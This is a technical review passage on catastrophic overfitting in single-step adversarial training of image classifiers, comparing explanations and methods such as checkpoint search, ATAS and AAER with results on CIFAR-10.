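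$$d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}, \qquad \begin{aligned} S_N &= \{x : f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x+\varepsilon s) = y\}\\ S_D &= \{x : f(x + k\varepsilon s) \ne y \text{ for some } 0<k<1\}\end{aligned}$$

In practice, they tested values of *k* in steps of 0.01. At a budget of 8/255, neighbouring test points differ by less than a tenth of a brightness level in each pixel value, so the check can miss only very narrow gaps.

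They then trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with random-start FGSM at 8/255. Distortion appeared at epoch 22, when PGD-7 accuracy collapsed. Unusually, this network recovered at around epoch 45, when distortion vanished and robustness returned, but it collapsed permanently at around epoch 71. In networks trained with PGD-2 or with TRADES, another multi-step method, distortion stayed at zero throughout.

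During the second collapse, the perturbations that PGD-7 found became smaller on average. PGD is unlikely to stop short of the edge of the perturbation range unless the loss is higher inside it, so the smaller perturbations are consistent with a weak interval in the interior.

The definition of the collapse doesn't imply distortion, because a network that resists FGSM but not PGD could be right along the whole FGSM line and wrong elsewhere in the box. The measurements show that the network is often wrong on the line itself. But distortion and the loss of robustness began in the same epoch, so we can't tell from the timing which caused the other.

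An earlier version of the paper, which Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) posted under the same title, contains an apparent counterexample. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained with GradAlign (the gradient-alignment penalty) lost its PGD robustness at epoch 67. By epoch 89 distortion had dropped to 0%, yet PGD-7 accuracy was still nearly zero, so a network can evidently be fragile without being distorted. However, this may have been a different failure from catastrophic overfitting, which leaves accuracy on FGSM-attacked images high. The finished network classified only 3.8% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly.

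### How PGD reaches the interior

Suppose PGD-2 starts from the unaltered image and takes two steps of ε/2. If no gradient component changes sign after the first step, the second step moves every pixel value to the edge of the perturbation range, and the result is exactly the FGSM example. If a component does change sign, the second step returns that pixel value to its original value. So without a random start, PGD-2 trains on points inside the range only once the loss is curved enough to change the sign of some gradient components.

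A random start leaves more pixel values inside the perturbation range, because two half-length steps often fall short of the edge. If the starting point doesn't affect the gradient signs, at most half the values can reach the edge. With more and shorter steps, the attack can also settle around a local maximum of the loss inside the range.

Under the local linearity explanation, such an interior example is useful because its loss is higher than the corner's. Under the coverage explanation, it would be useful even if its loss were lower, because a network that classifies examples correctly at the edge of the perturbation range may still misclassify those closer to the original image. When the loss is linear, the corner has the highest loss, so only the coverage explanation gives a reason to train on some weaker examples as well.

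Kim and colleagues partly mix these ideas. They say the attack misses the true maximum because its distance is fixed, and they first define the task as finding the fraction *k* with the highest loss. But their method trains on the smallest fraction that fools the network. If an image is misclassified from 60% of the distance onwards and the loss keeps rising, the highest loss is at 100%, but the method aims for 60%.

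### Training on the smallest perturbation that fools the network

The method adds a short search to random-start FGSM. For each image, the program does the following:

1. It computes a perturbation δ in the usual way, with a random start and one sign step of 1.25ε.
2. It runs the network on *c* checkpoints, evenly spaced between the image and the end of δ. With *c* = 3, these lie at one third, two thirds and the whole of δ.
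3. It picks the smallest fraction at which the network gives the wrong label. If the network was already wrong at the random starting point, the program uses the unaltered image. If the network is right at every checkpoint, the program uses the whole of δ.
4. It updates the weights on the chosen example.

Suppose the network classifies an image correctly at one third of the full perturbation distance and at the full distance, but not at two thirds. Ordinary single-step training uses the full distance, where there is little to correct, while the new method trains at two thirds. Early in training, the network misclassifies almost every image even before any perturbation, so the method leaves most training examples unaltered. The average perturbation grows as the network improves.

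The checkpoints need only forward passes, which take less computation and memory than gradients. Kim and colleagues compared networks trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, using three runs per method.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Three checkpoints | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
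| GradAlign | 83.9% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The checkpoints prevented the collapse and added little time, and distortion stayed at zero. Robust accuracy is low in every row partly because robust overfitting also occurred in these long runs. PGD-7 accuracy on the training images came close to 100% with checkpoints, as it did with multi-step training. On Tiny ImageNet, the method reached 7.8% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 10.3% for PGD-2 and zero for random-start FGSM.

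### Retests at larger budgets

These results all use a budget of 8/255. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues later tested the method on CIFAR-10 in *Make Some Noise* (2022), training for 30 epochs at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They tuned it separately for each budget and measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Budget | Checkpoint method, clean | Checkpoint method, robust | FGSM with random start, robust | PGD-10, robust |
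|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 91.10% | 60.51% | 66.12% | 68.29% |
| 8/255 | 89.02% | 33.01% | 46.08% | 51.33% |
| 12/255 | 88.35% | 13.11% | 0.00% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 90.45% | 1.88% | 0.00% | 32.22% |

*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) repeats the figures for the three larger budgets and lists the method among those that still collapse under strong attacks. At 8/255, the method did 13 points worse than ordinary random-start training, which had not collapsed in this short run. On two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, its robust accuracy at 12/255 was zero.

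The checkpoint method probably went wrong by training on rather weak examples. Training on stronger attacks usually lowers clean accuracy, and with PGD-10 training it fell from 80.71% at 8/255 to 62.11% at 16/255. With the checkpoint method, it stayed around 90%. Once the network misclassifies an image at a small fraction of δ, the method never uses a larger fraction for that image.

De Jorge and colleagues could not prevent the collapse at large budgets by adding checkpoints, even with twice the largest number that Kim and colleagues had tested. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) also saw the collapse in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* when they ran the original code with three checkpoints. On CIFAR-10 at 12/255, accuracy was 6.50% under PGD-10, 1.16% under PGD-50 and 0.03% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.09% even at the smaller budget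 of 8/255.

This is evidence against the claim that the size of the single-step perturbation is the only cause. All the checkpoints for an image lie on one line through a 3,072-dimensional box, so a network can classify every checkpoint correctly and still misclassify points off the line. PGD can reach those points because it can change direction at every step.

### Images with steep losses collapse first

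Huang and colleagues accept that the collapse comes from a distorted loss inside the range, but ask which images' loss distorts first. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using random-start FGSM with a perturbation range of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, which did not cause a collapse. They ranked the images by the length of each one's loss gradient, averaged over the 30 epochs. A longer gradient means a steeper loss.

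Next, they trained a new network with a step of 14/255, which was large enough to cause a collapse. The 10% of images with the largest gradients distorted first, and their average loss peaked in the middle of the range. The 10% with the smallest gradients distorted much less.

They also trained separate networks on the 20%, 30% and 40% of images with the longest gradients, and on groups of the same sizes with the shortest gradients. Every network received the same number of weight updates, and the classes were nearly balanced in every group. None of the networks collapsed with a step of 10/255. As the step grew, the networks trained on long-gradient images collapsed first.

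Under the error bound from the local linearity explanation, a long gradient helps the attack, because the predicted gain is then larger relative to the error from curvature. For the result to fit this bound, the long-gradient images must also have more curvature. Huang and colleagues suppose this when they describe the loss around these images as less smooth. The images may also be harder to classify in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate gradient length as the cause.

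Their method, ATAS, gives each image its own step size. For image *i*, the program keeps a running average *v* of the squared gradient length and sets

$$v_i \leftarrow \tfrac12 v_i + \tfrac12\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c+\sqrt{v_i}}$$

Here *c* is a small constant, unrelated to the number of checkpoints, and γ/*c* is 16/255. The step size is close to 16/255 for an image with almost no gradient, 8/255 if √*v* equals *c*, and 4/255 if √*v* is three times *c*. The attack already requires these gradients, so the adjustment adds almost no computation.

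ATAS also starts each attack from the perturbation it stored for the same image in the previous epoch, an idea from the older method ATTA. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ATAS reached 45.38% accuracy under AutoAttack after 0.30 hours of training, compared with 45.97% after 1.23 hours for PGD-10 training. ATTA with a fixed step of 4/255 also avoided collapse and reached 42.51%, so the adaptive step accounts for only part of the result. But when Huang and colleagues increased ATTA's fixed step to 8/255, training collapsed, while ATAS stayed stable with steps that averaged 9.3/255.

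### Coverage or smaller perturbations?

The checkpoint method both trains on interior points and makes the average perturbation smaller. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues recorded the average size of their method's perturbations in each epoch, then ran ordinary random-start training with that size as the budget for every image. The training still collapsed, so a smaller average was not enough, and choosing the size for each image made a difference. ATAS supports this conclusion, since its steps were longer on average than the fixed step that failed.

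The method of de Jorge and colleagues, which uses noise without clipping, also covers much of the inside of the perturbation range. It avoids catastrophic overfitting with perturbations longer than FGSM's. It first adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value and then moves the value a full step of ε, which makes the average squared length of the perturbation 7/3 times that of FGSM. About half of the pixel values still end within ε of their original values, because the noise and the step often partly cancel.

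The best evidence for coverage is a simple baseline from the same paper. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied the random-start FGSM perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1, without searching for the points where the network fails. This avoided catastrophic overfitting at every perturbation budget they tested and gave higher robust accuracy than the checkpoint method on all three datasets.

Random scaling also shortens the perturbation to about 58% of its usual length, so size could still explain the result. A comparison in a larger network makes this less likely. With random scaling at 16/255, the perturbation was about as long as a plain FGSM step of 8.2/255, and training did not collapse. Ordinary random-start training at 8/255 did collapse, even though its perturbation was shorter, equivalent to a step of 7.1/255. Random scaling still isn't a good defence, because at 16/255 it left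 the larger network with 8.47% robust accuracy, compared with 32.5% for PGD-10 training.

Training on interior examples therefore seems able to prevent the collapse, but multi-step training may not depend on it. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed PGD examples out to the corners, the network trained on no interior examples and did equally well. The attack had still computed gradients at interior points before moving each example to a corner, which suggests that PGD protects the network mainly through the gradients it computes along the way and less through where its examples end up.

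## Third explanation: multi-step training produces fewer abnormal examples

In adversarial training, the attack step is meant to raise the loss. Near catastrophic overfitting, it sometimes lowers the loss instead, so the network trains on an image that has become easier to classify. Lin and colleagues call such images abnormal adversarial examples. They argue that a few of them appear before the collapse, and that training on them is why it happens so fast. If so, multi-step training may be safer because an attack that takes short steps and recomputes its gradient rarely produces abnormal examples.

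### When an attack step lowers the loss

The definition compares the loss at the random starting point η with the loss after one step of size α. An example is abnormal if

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta+\alpha s),\,y\big) \;<\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),\,y\big), \qquad s=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)$$

Suppose the loss is 1.0 at the unaltered image, 1.2 at the random start and 1.1 after the step. The example is abnormal because the step lowered the loss, even though the loss is still higher than at the unaltered image. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the network classifies the example correctly, so the network may still misclassify an abnormal example or correctly classify a normal one.

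By the error bound from the first explanation, and leaving clipping aside, the loss can fall only if ‖g‖₁ is below βdα/2, where *g* is the gradient at the random start. A shorter step lowers this threshold, so fewer images can fall below it. But falling below it doesn't make an example abnormal. The constant β stands for the fastest change of gradient in any direction, whereas the loss falls only if it bends downwards along the step itself. For a loss with second derivatives, the change over the step is

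$$\alpha\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,s^{\top}Hs$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives at some point along the step. The loss therefore falls exactly when *sᵀHs*, the curvature along the step, is below −2‖g‖₁/α. In the earlier one-dimensional example, this happens for any step longer than two thirds of the budget. (For ReLU networks these formulas are again only a guide.)

The recommended step size for random-start FGSM is 1.25ε. With the same gradient, it takes 2.5 times as much downward curvature to make a PGD-2 step of ε/2 lower the loss as it does for the FGSM step, and 6.25 times as much for a PGD-10 step of ε/5. Clipping shortens many FGSM steps, so PGD's actual advantage is smaller.

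Experiments with the step size are also consistent with this explanation. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 did not collapse, and that longer steps from the unaltered image made collapse more likely.

### How abnormal examples could multiply

Lin and colleagues argue that a few failed attacks, which would do little harm on their own, lead to more through a vicious circle that works roughly as follows.

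1. Training leaves the loss slightly distorted around some images. For these, the attack step passes over the region of high loss and ends at a point where the loss is lower than at the start.
2. The weight update lowers the loss at that point further, as it does for every training example. With a normal example this repairs a weakness. With an abnormal one, it deepens the dip at the end of the step and leaves the high loss in between untouched.
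3. All images share the same weights, so the distortion spreads, and the step overshoots for more of them.
4. The next batch contains more abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the network more strongly.

A process like this could explain why the collapse is so sudden. The number of abnormal examples stays low while each one produces, on average, less than one more. Once that average passes one, the number grows exponentially, and a network can go from nearly healthy to collapsed in a few updates.

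The argument has a gap at the second step. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, an example changes the weights less as the network becomes more confident of the correct answer, so an abnormal example that the network already classifies correctly with near certainty has little effect. The circle therefore depends on abnormal examples whose loss is still considerable after the attack step, and these most likely come from images that are hard for the network or that it misclassifies.

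### Counts at a budget of 16/255

Lin and colleagues counted abnormal examples while training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with random-start FGSM. They used a budget of 16/255, at which this method reliably fails. The network collapsed in epoch 9, after a small number of abnormal examples had already appeared. At epoch 8, the loss was visibly more curved around an abnormal example than around a normal one. This difference largely follows from the definition of an abnormal example, because the loss can't fall after an uphill step unless it is curved.

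They also tracked how much the attack step changed the loss on the abnormal examples, and the squared distance it moved the network's raw output scores for them. All three quantities rose sharply.

| Measured on abnormal examples | At the onset, relative to before | At the peak, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 19 times | about 66 times |
| Fall in loss caused by the step | 17 times | 43 times |
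| Change in the output scores | 13 times | about 62 times |

A 66-fold rise in abnormal examples is possible only if at most about 1.5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were abnormal beforehand. The number of abnormal examples stayed high until the end of training.

During epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70. The two curves were nearly mirror images. The vicious circle would produce this pattern, but so would something else that distorted the network, with abnormal examples as only a symptom.

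Lin and colleagues argue from the order of events that abnormal examples play a causal role. Before the collapse, the attack step changed the output scores of normal and abnormal examples by similar amounts. The change then rose sharply for abnormal examples at the onset of the collapse, and for normal examples one epoch later. They infer that the distortion comes mainly from the abnormal examples and then spreads to the normal ones.

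The delay may simply be an effect of averaging. If the plotted values are averages over whole epochs, most of the abnormal examples in epoch 9 come from after the collapse began, whereas the normal examples include almost everything from the batches before it. The average for normal examples would then lag behind even if both groups changed at the same moment. The collapse took only 18 updates, so epoch averages can't show which group changed first.

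Interventions are better evidence than timing. Leaving abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse, which suggests that training on them speeds it up. Lin and colleagues then kept the single-step attack but added a penalty on the number of abnormal examples and on the unusual changes in their loss and output scores. At 16/255, the network trained with this penalty finished with 23.87% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 0.00% without it. In epoch 9, when the unpenalised network collapsed, the penalised one had 29 times fewer abnormal examples.

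An experiment in repairing collapsed networks also fits the idea that ineffective examples keep them collapsed. In *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM until it collapsed at epoch 16. They then switched to a method that blends each new adversarial example with the one stored for the same image in the previous epoch. The stored example gets more weight the more confidently the network classifies the new one correctly. The switch restored robustness, and it did the same on Tiny ImageNet after a different single-step method had collapsed at epoch 50. The method also changes the loss function, so the recovery may not be due entirely to the stored examples.

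### Attacks that correct the network's mistakes

*Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides independent support by sorting training examples differently. It uses only the class the network chooses for each image before and after the attack, which gives five cases.

| Case | Unaltered image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | wrong |
| 2 | correct | correct |
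| 3 | wrong | same wrong class |
| 4 | wrong | correct |
| 5 | wrong | a different wrong class |

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM, using a budget and step size of 8/255. When it collapsed at epoch 91, case 1 became rare, as expected, since the network now classified most FGSM examples correctly. Unexpectedly, the attack also corrected most of the network's mistakes on clean images (case 4), even though it was computed to make the network's answers worse. The researchers call this label flipping.

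Label flipping and abnormal examples overlap heavily but are not identical. When an attack turns a wrong answer into the right one, the probability of the true class nearly always rises, so the loss falls, although that probability can drop slightly if the probabilities of all the leading classes drop together. However, Tong and colleagues measure the attack's effect from the unaltered image, while Lin and colleagues measure it from the random start. Case 2 is also ambiguous because it includes both attacks that raised the loss too little to fool the network and attacks that lowered it.

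Label flipping does help fill the gap in the vicious circle. Images that the network misclassifies have a high loss, so they strongly affect the weight updates. If the attack lowers that loss without eliminating it, the update still reinforces the network's wrong response to the perturbation.

Tong and colleagues tested the role of misclassified images by varying which images they attacked during training. In one run they attacked only the images that the network classified correctly and trained on the rest unaltered. In a second they attacked only the misclassified images, and in a third they attacked every image. Accuracy oscillated sharply when they attacked only the misclassified images. Attacking only the correctly classified ones was steadier, but gave lower robust accuracy than attacking every image.

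They conclude that adversarial examples made from misclassified images are both useful and destabilising. But the set of misclassified images shrinks when the network improves and grows when it gets worse, so the amount of adversarial training in the second run rose and fell with the network's accuracy. That could produce oscillations by itself, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

The five cases also suggest why clean accuracy survives the collapse. Once most examples fall into cases 2 and 4, the attacked images are nearly harmless, and training on them resembles ordinary training with some added noise. Tong and colleagues describe this as an imbalance between the two halves of adversarial training, in which the minimisation outweighs the maximisation. The imbalance explains the intact clean accuracy better than it explains the speed of the collapse, for which the vicious circle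 offers a reason. A network that merely stopped receiving useful examples would presumably lose its robustness more gradually.

### From one step to several

Lin and colleagues developed their account for single-step training and didn't use it to explain why PGD training is stable. The claim that multi-step training resists the collapse because it produces fewer abnormal examples is a natural inference from that account, since an attack that rarely lowers the loss would stop the vicious circle before it starts.

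The definition has to change before anyone can test the inference, because it covers only one step. Let δ₀ be the starting perturbation and δ_K the perturbation after *K* steps. One option is to call the finished example abnormal if

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_K),y\big) \;<\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_0),y\big)$$

The other is to call an attack abnormal if any single step lowers the loss. With *K* = 1, both match the original definition. With more steps, this second definition is broader. The changes in loss over the steps add up to the total change, so a finished example can have a lower loss than its starting point only if at least one step lowered the loss. But a step can lower the loss and the finished example can still have a higher loss than its starting point, if the other steps raise it enough.

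In the earlier one-dimensional example with steps of a quarter of the budget, every second step lowers the loss, even though the attack stays close to the maximum. PGD does the same whenever it settles around a peak. If we judged examples by single steps, we would therefore label many of PGD's best examples abnormal. Comparing the finished example with the starting point fits the vicious-circle argument better, because the weight update uses only the finished example.

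On this definition, a multi-step attack is less likely to produce an abnormal example because it takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. After an overshoot, the new gradient usually points back towards higher loss. Ignoring clipping, the finished example can't be abnormal if the gradient stays above the threshold βdα/2 at every point the attack visits.

"Fewer abnormal examples" could also mean two things. PGD might produce fewer than FGSM on the same network because it searches more carefully. Or PGD training might keep the loss so smooth that even FGSM would produce few on the resulting network. The inference holds only if the first is true early on, while the distortion is slight. The second could follow later, as training on effective examples flattens the loss. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run both attacks on the same saved networks and count the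 abnormal examples from each.

The nearest thing to such a measurement is older than the term "abnormal". Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, divided the loss on the adversarial examples by the loss on the same images without the attack:

$$R_\varepsilon=\frac{\text{loss on attacked images}}{\text{loss on unaltered images}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the attack makes the images easier to classify overall. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with FGSM, the ratio rose, then dropped quickly, and was below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. In multi-step training it rose and levelled off.

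They also tested the networks on FGSM examples computed from a separate, ordinarily trained network, so that the network in training couldn't influence the attack. For the single-step network, the loss on these examples began to rise just as the ratio began to fall, which means its own training examples were getting weaker while the separate network's examples were harming it more. The multi-step network showed no such rise in loss.

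This comparison uses the right quantity, a change in loss, and includes a multi-step network. But it uses an easy dataset, and an average can hide a few abnormal examples. Those few matter because the vicious circle is supposed to begin while most attacks still work.

Other comparisons measure how often the attack fools the network. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tracks this success rate on CIFAR-10. The rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 in plain FGSM training and at epoch 74 with a random start, and robust accuracy dropped with it. With PGD-2, some training examples still fooled the network after 110 epochs. A follow-up, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), states that the collapse occurs when the adversarial examples deteriorate in quality, and contrasts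 this with PGD-2 training. In 2021, Wang and colleagues had similarly credited the stability of PGD-2, PGD-4 and PGD-8 training to stronger examples.

These statements come close to the inference, but a low success rate doesn't mean the loss is falling, since an attack can raise the loss on every image without fooling the network on any. The drop in success is also weak evidence about causes, because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define the collapse as including a sudden rise in accuracy under the training attack.

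The 2022 paper offers a more useful idea, which is that PGD-2 amounts to FGSM with a better starting point, since the first step moves the image to a place where the second can attack effectively. The paper imitates this without the extra gradient by starting each single-step attack from perturbations or gradients stored earlier in training. None of its three versions of this method collapsed at 8/255, but when Lin and colleagues ran the published code at 12/255, they measured only 5.19% robust accuracy.

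*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the training losses of one of these versions with those of random-start FGSM at 8/255. Under random-start FGSM, most examples had losses between 1 and 3.5 at first, but the number with losses below 0.5 grew steadily until the network collapsed. With the stored starting points, most losses stayed between 1.5 and 3 throughout, and the network did not collapse. So the attack seems to weaken for some images well before it fails for most of them, and a better starting point seems to prevent this.

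Low-loss examples, too, only partly match the abnormal ones, because an easy image can have a low loss both before and after a normal attack step. Gui and colleagues also found that discarding every example with a loss below 1 prevented the collapse, but so did discarding the roughly 1% with losses above 4.5, so the low-loss examples are probably not the only cause.

This explanation still lacks a count of abnormal examples over the course of PGD training, compared with the count for FGSM at the same budget. Lin and colleagues mention finding abnormal examples in multi-step training too, but they don't report how many.

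## Evidence against the abnormal-example explanation

The abnormal-example explanation combines three claims. The weakest is that abnormal examples are a sign of catastrophic overfitting because their number rises when it happens. A stronger claim is that training on them speeds up the overfitting. The strongest is that multi-step training stays stable because it produces few of them. The evidence mostly counts against the strongest claim, and much of it comes from the paper that introduced the explanation.

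### Abnormal examples in stable multi-step training

Lin and colleagues also found abnormal examples in multi-step training, and took this as a sign that the loss of these networks isn't smooth at some points either. Yet their PGD-2 and PGD-10 runs on CIFAR-10 stayed robust at budgets where random-start FGSM ended with 0.00% robust accuracy. So the presence of abnormal examples is not enough to cause catastrophic overfitting.

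The explanation could still hold if PGD training produces some abnormal examples, because it only requires fewer of them. A small, steady number might not be enough to start the vicious circle, but without counts from multi-step training, we can't tell whether the number was small.

The single-step counts suggest that the number of abnormal examples alone doesn't decide whether a network collapses. In epoch 9, at a perturbation size of 16/255, the unpenalised network had 19 times as many abnormal examples as before its collapse, and 29 times as many as the penalised network. The penalised network therefore had very roughly two thirds (19/29) as many as the unpenalised one had before collapsing. Despite these similar levels, only the unpenalised network collapsed, probably because the two networks responded differently to abnormal examples.

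Other papers offer only substitutes for a count of abnormal examples in multi-step training. Jia and colleagues tracked attack success rates, which never dropped sharply during PGD-2 training but don't show whether the attack lowered the loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Anomaly-aware Adversarial Training* (Tang, Lou and colleagues, 2023) also describes some training examples as abnormal and divides them into two cases. It compares each attacked image with the original rather than with a random starting point, so its cases may not match Lin and colleagues' definition.

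*Batch-in-Batch* (2024) tracks how often a single-step attack and PGD-10 fool networks during training on CIFAR-10. As training went on, PGD-10 succeeded much more often than the single-step attack, both on a network trained with single-step examples and on one trained with PGD-10. A single step therefore becomes a rather poor attack even on a PGD-trained network, and such a network can evidently tolerate an uneven loss surface. If abnormal examples are scarce in PGD training, the multi-step attack is probably a large part of the reason, since the loss surface isn't smooth enough to make single steps reliable.

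A proper comparison would need two networks trained with the same initial weights, budget and order of images, one with random-start FGSM and the other with PGD. Researchers would save both networks every few batches, because the collapse can take fewer than 20 weight updates. They would then run both attacks on every saved network from the same random starting points and count the abnormal examples. If the explanation is right, PGD should produce clearly fewer abnormal examples than FGSM on the FGSM-trained network before its robustness begins to fall. If the counts differ only afterwards, the scarcity of abnormal examples in PGD training is more likely a result of its stability than the cause.

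### Leaving abnormal examples out

Before designing a penalty, Lin and colleagues tried training on the normal examples alone, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. If training on abnormal examples were the only thing that distorted the network, leaving them out should have prevented the collapse. By Lin and colleagues' own account, abnormal examples are partly a symptom of the distortion, because the distorted network generates them, and discarding them does not make the network smoother.

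The best defence of the explanation is that PGD training finds stronger adversarial examples for the images on which a single step fails, rather than dropping those images. Discarding an abnormal example leaves the high loss along the attack step unchanged, whereas a PGD example might land near that high loss and allow training to reduce it.

A fairer experiment would replace each abnormal example with a PGD example of the same image and keep single-step examples for all the others. If this prevented the collapse, the explanation would have much stronger support. Wang and colleagues repaired a network after it had collapsed, which gives the explanation some support, but their method changed the examples for every image.

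The delay is also weaker evidence than it appears. Lin and colleagues don't say how long it was, and they report no control run that dropped the same number of normal examples. Such a control matters because Gui and colleagues prevented a collapse at 8/255 by discarding the roughly 1% of examples with the highest losses. Evidently, leaving out a small group of examples can stabilise single-step training even when the attack on those examples was very effective.

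### What the penalty acts on

The success of Lin and colleagues' penalty, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), is the strongest evidence for their account. With random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 32.17% at a budget of 12/255 and to 10.62% at 32/255. With plain FGSM, it raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 46.66% at 8/255. It adds only 0.2 seconds to an 11-second epoch. It is unclear whether the penalty works by getting rid of abnormal examples.

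For a batch of *m* images, of which *n* are abnormal, the penalty is

$$\text{AAER}=\lambda_1\frac{n}{m}\Big(\lambda_2\,C+\lambda_3\max(D_{\text{abn}}-D_{\text{norm}},\,0)\Big)$$

Here *C* is the average fall in loss that the attack step causes on the abnormal examples. *D* is the average squared distance that the step moves the network's output scores, measured separately for abnormal and normal examples. The three λs are weights. The program adds this penalty to the usual loss on the attacked images.

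Lin and colleagues trained networks at 16/255 with different combinations of the three terms to see which ones matter. They measured robust accuracy using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Terms in the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 75.14% | 0.00% |
| Fall in loss | 77.22% | 0.00% |
| Output change | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Number and fall in loss | 76.19% | 0.00% |
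| Number and output change | 56.65% | 23.29% |
| Fall in loss and output change | 16.68% | 12.56% |
| All three | 64.56% | 23.87% |

The test in the first row is probably uninformative. Penalising the number *n* of abnormal examples did nothing, which seems to count against the explanation, but gradient descent had no way to reduce the penalty. A very small change in the weights almost never alters which examples are abnormal, so *n*/*m* is flat as a function of the weights except for sudden jumps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

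The formula doesn't replace the count with a smooth approximation. Unless the program does, the number-only run is ordinary random-start training with a constant added to the loss. The results are consistent with this. Training without any penalty at this budget also ended with 0.00% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 66.54% and varied by about 12 points between runs, so the 75.14% in the table is within that range.

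The number of abnormal examples, *n*, still matters as a multiplier. *C* is an average over these examples, so multiplying it by *n*/*m* gives a sum over them divided by the batch size, *m*. The penalty is then small when abnormal examples are rare and grows with their number. Without the multiplier, a single abnormal example in a batch of 128 would carry 128 times as much weight.

The penalty on output change alone seems to have been so strong that the network learned almost nothing. Clean accuracy was only 13.61%, and robust accuracy was 9.77%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gave the same answer for every image would score 10% on both measures. Lin and colleagues nevertheless read the robust accuracy as a partial success.

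The fourth row is harder to dismiss. With both the number and the fall in loss, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\;L_i^{\text{start}}-L_i^{\text{end}}\big)$$

where the two losses are those at the random starting point and after the attack step. This is positive exactly when an example is abnormal, and it has a usable gradient. At 16/255, Lin and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 7. With those values, and counting the ordinary training loss as well, an abnormal example contributes

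$$\frac{1}{m}\big(7L_i^{\text{start}}-6L_i^{\text{end}}\big)$$

The weight update now pushes the loss at the end of the step up instead of down. This goes further than leaving the example out and reverses the part of the vicious circle in which training deepens the dip. Yet the network finished with 0.00% robust accuracy. The penalty was probably not too weak, because penalizing the fall in loss failed both with and without the *n*/*m* multiplier, which makes the penalty much stronger when abnormal examples are rare.

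A defender could still say that the penalty never got rid of the abnormal examples in that run. Lin and colleagues give counts only for the full penalty, so this is possible. If the abnormal examples did disappear, however, the network collapsed without them. Nothing in the definition rules that out. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is

$$\text{loss}(t)=1+2t-1.9t^2,\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

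The loss rises from 1 to about 1.53 roughly halfway through a full step, then falls to 1.1 at the end. The example is normal because the full step raised the loss, but the step ends well below the peak. A network could become fragile around many such peaks without producing any abnormal examples.

Multiplying the output change by the share of abnormal examples is the combination that works in AAER, and it reaches 23.29% robust accuracy. Adding the fall in loss raises robust accuracy by only about half a point, but clean accuracy by eight points. Penalising large output changes makes the network smoother, so AAER's success fits the local linearity explanation about as well as the abnormal-example one.

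One comparison favours the abnormal-example account. Lin and colleagues also tried single-step versions of TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, two older methods that penalise differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images. Both apply the penalty to every image, not just those with abnormal examples. Added to random-start FGSM at 16/255, neither achieved more than 0.01% robust accuracy, so it may help to target the images with abnormal examples. But the penalties also differ from AAER's in form and strength, and AAER failed at this budget when Lin and colleagues lowered the weight of its output term from 3.25 to 2.25.

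### Adding the penalty to multi-step training

Lin and colleagues also tried AAER in multi-step training and found no settings that improved robustness. AAER penalizes abnormal examples, so we might expect it to help if those examples were harming PGD-trained networks.

But the explanation itself predicts that the penalty would help little. If abnormal examples are rare in PGD training, *n*/*m* is close to zero and the penalty has almost nothing to act on. The penalty also made little difference in single-step training that didn't collapse. In Lin and colleagues' 30-epoch runs of random-start FGSM at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 46.01% to 46.14%.

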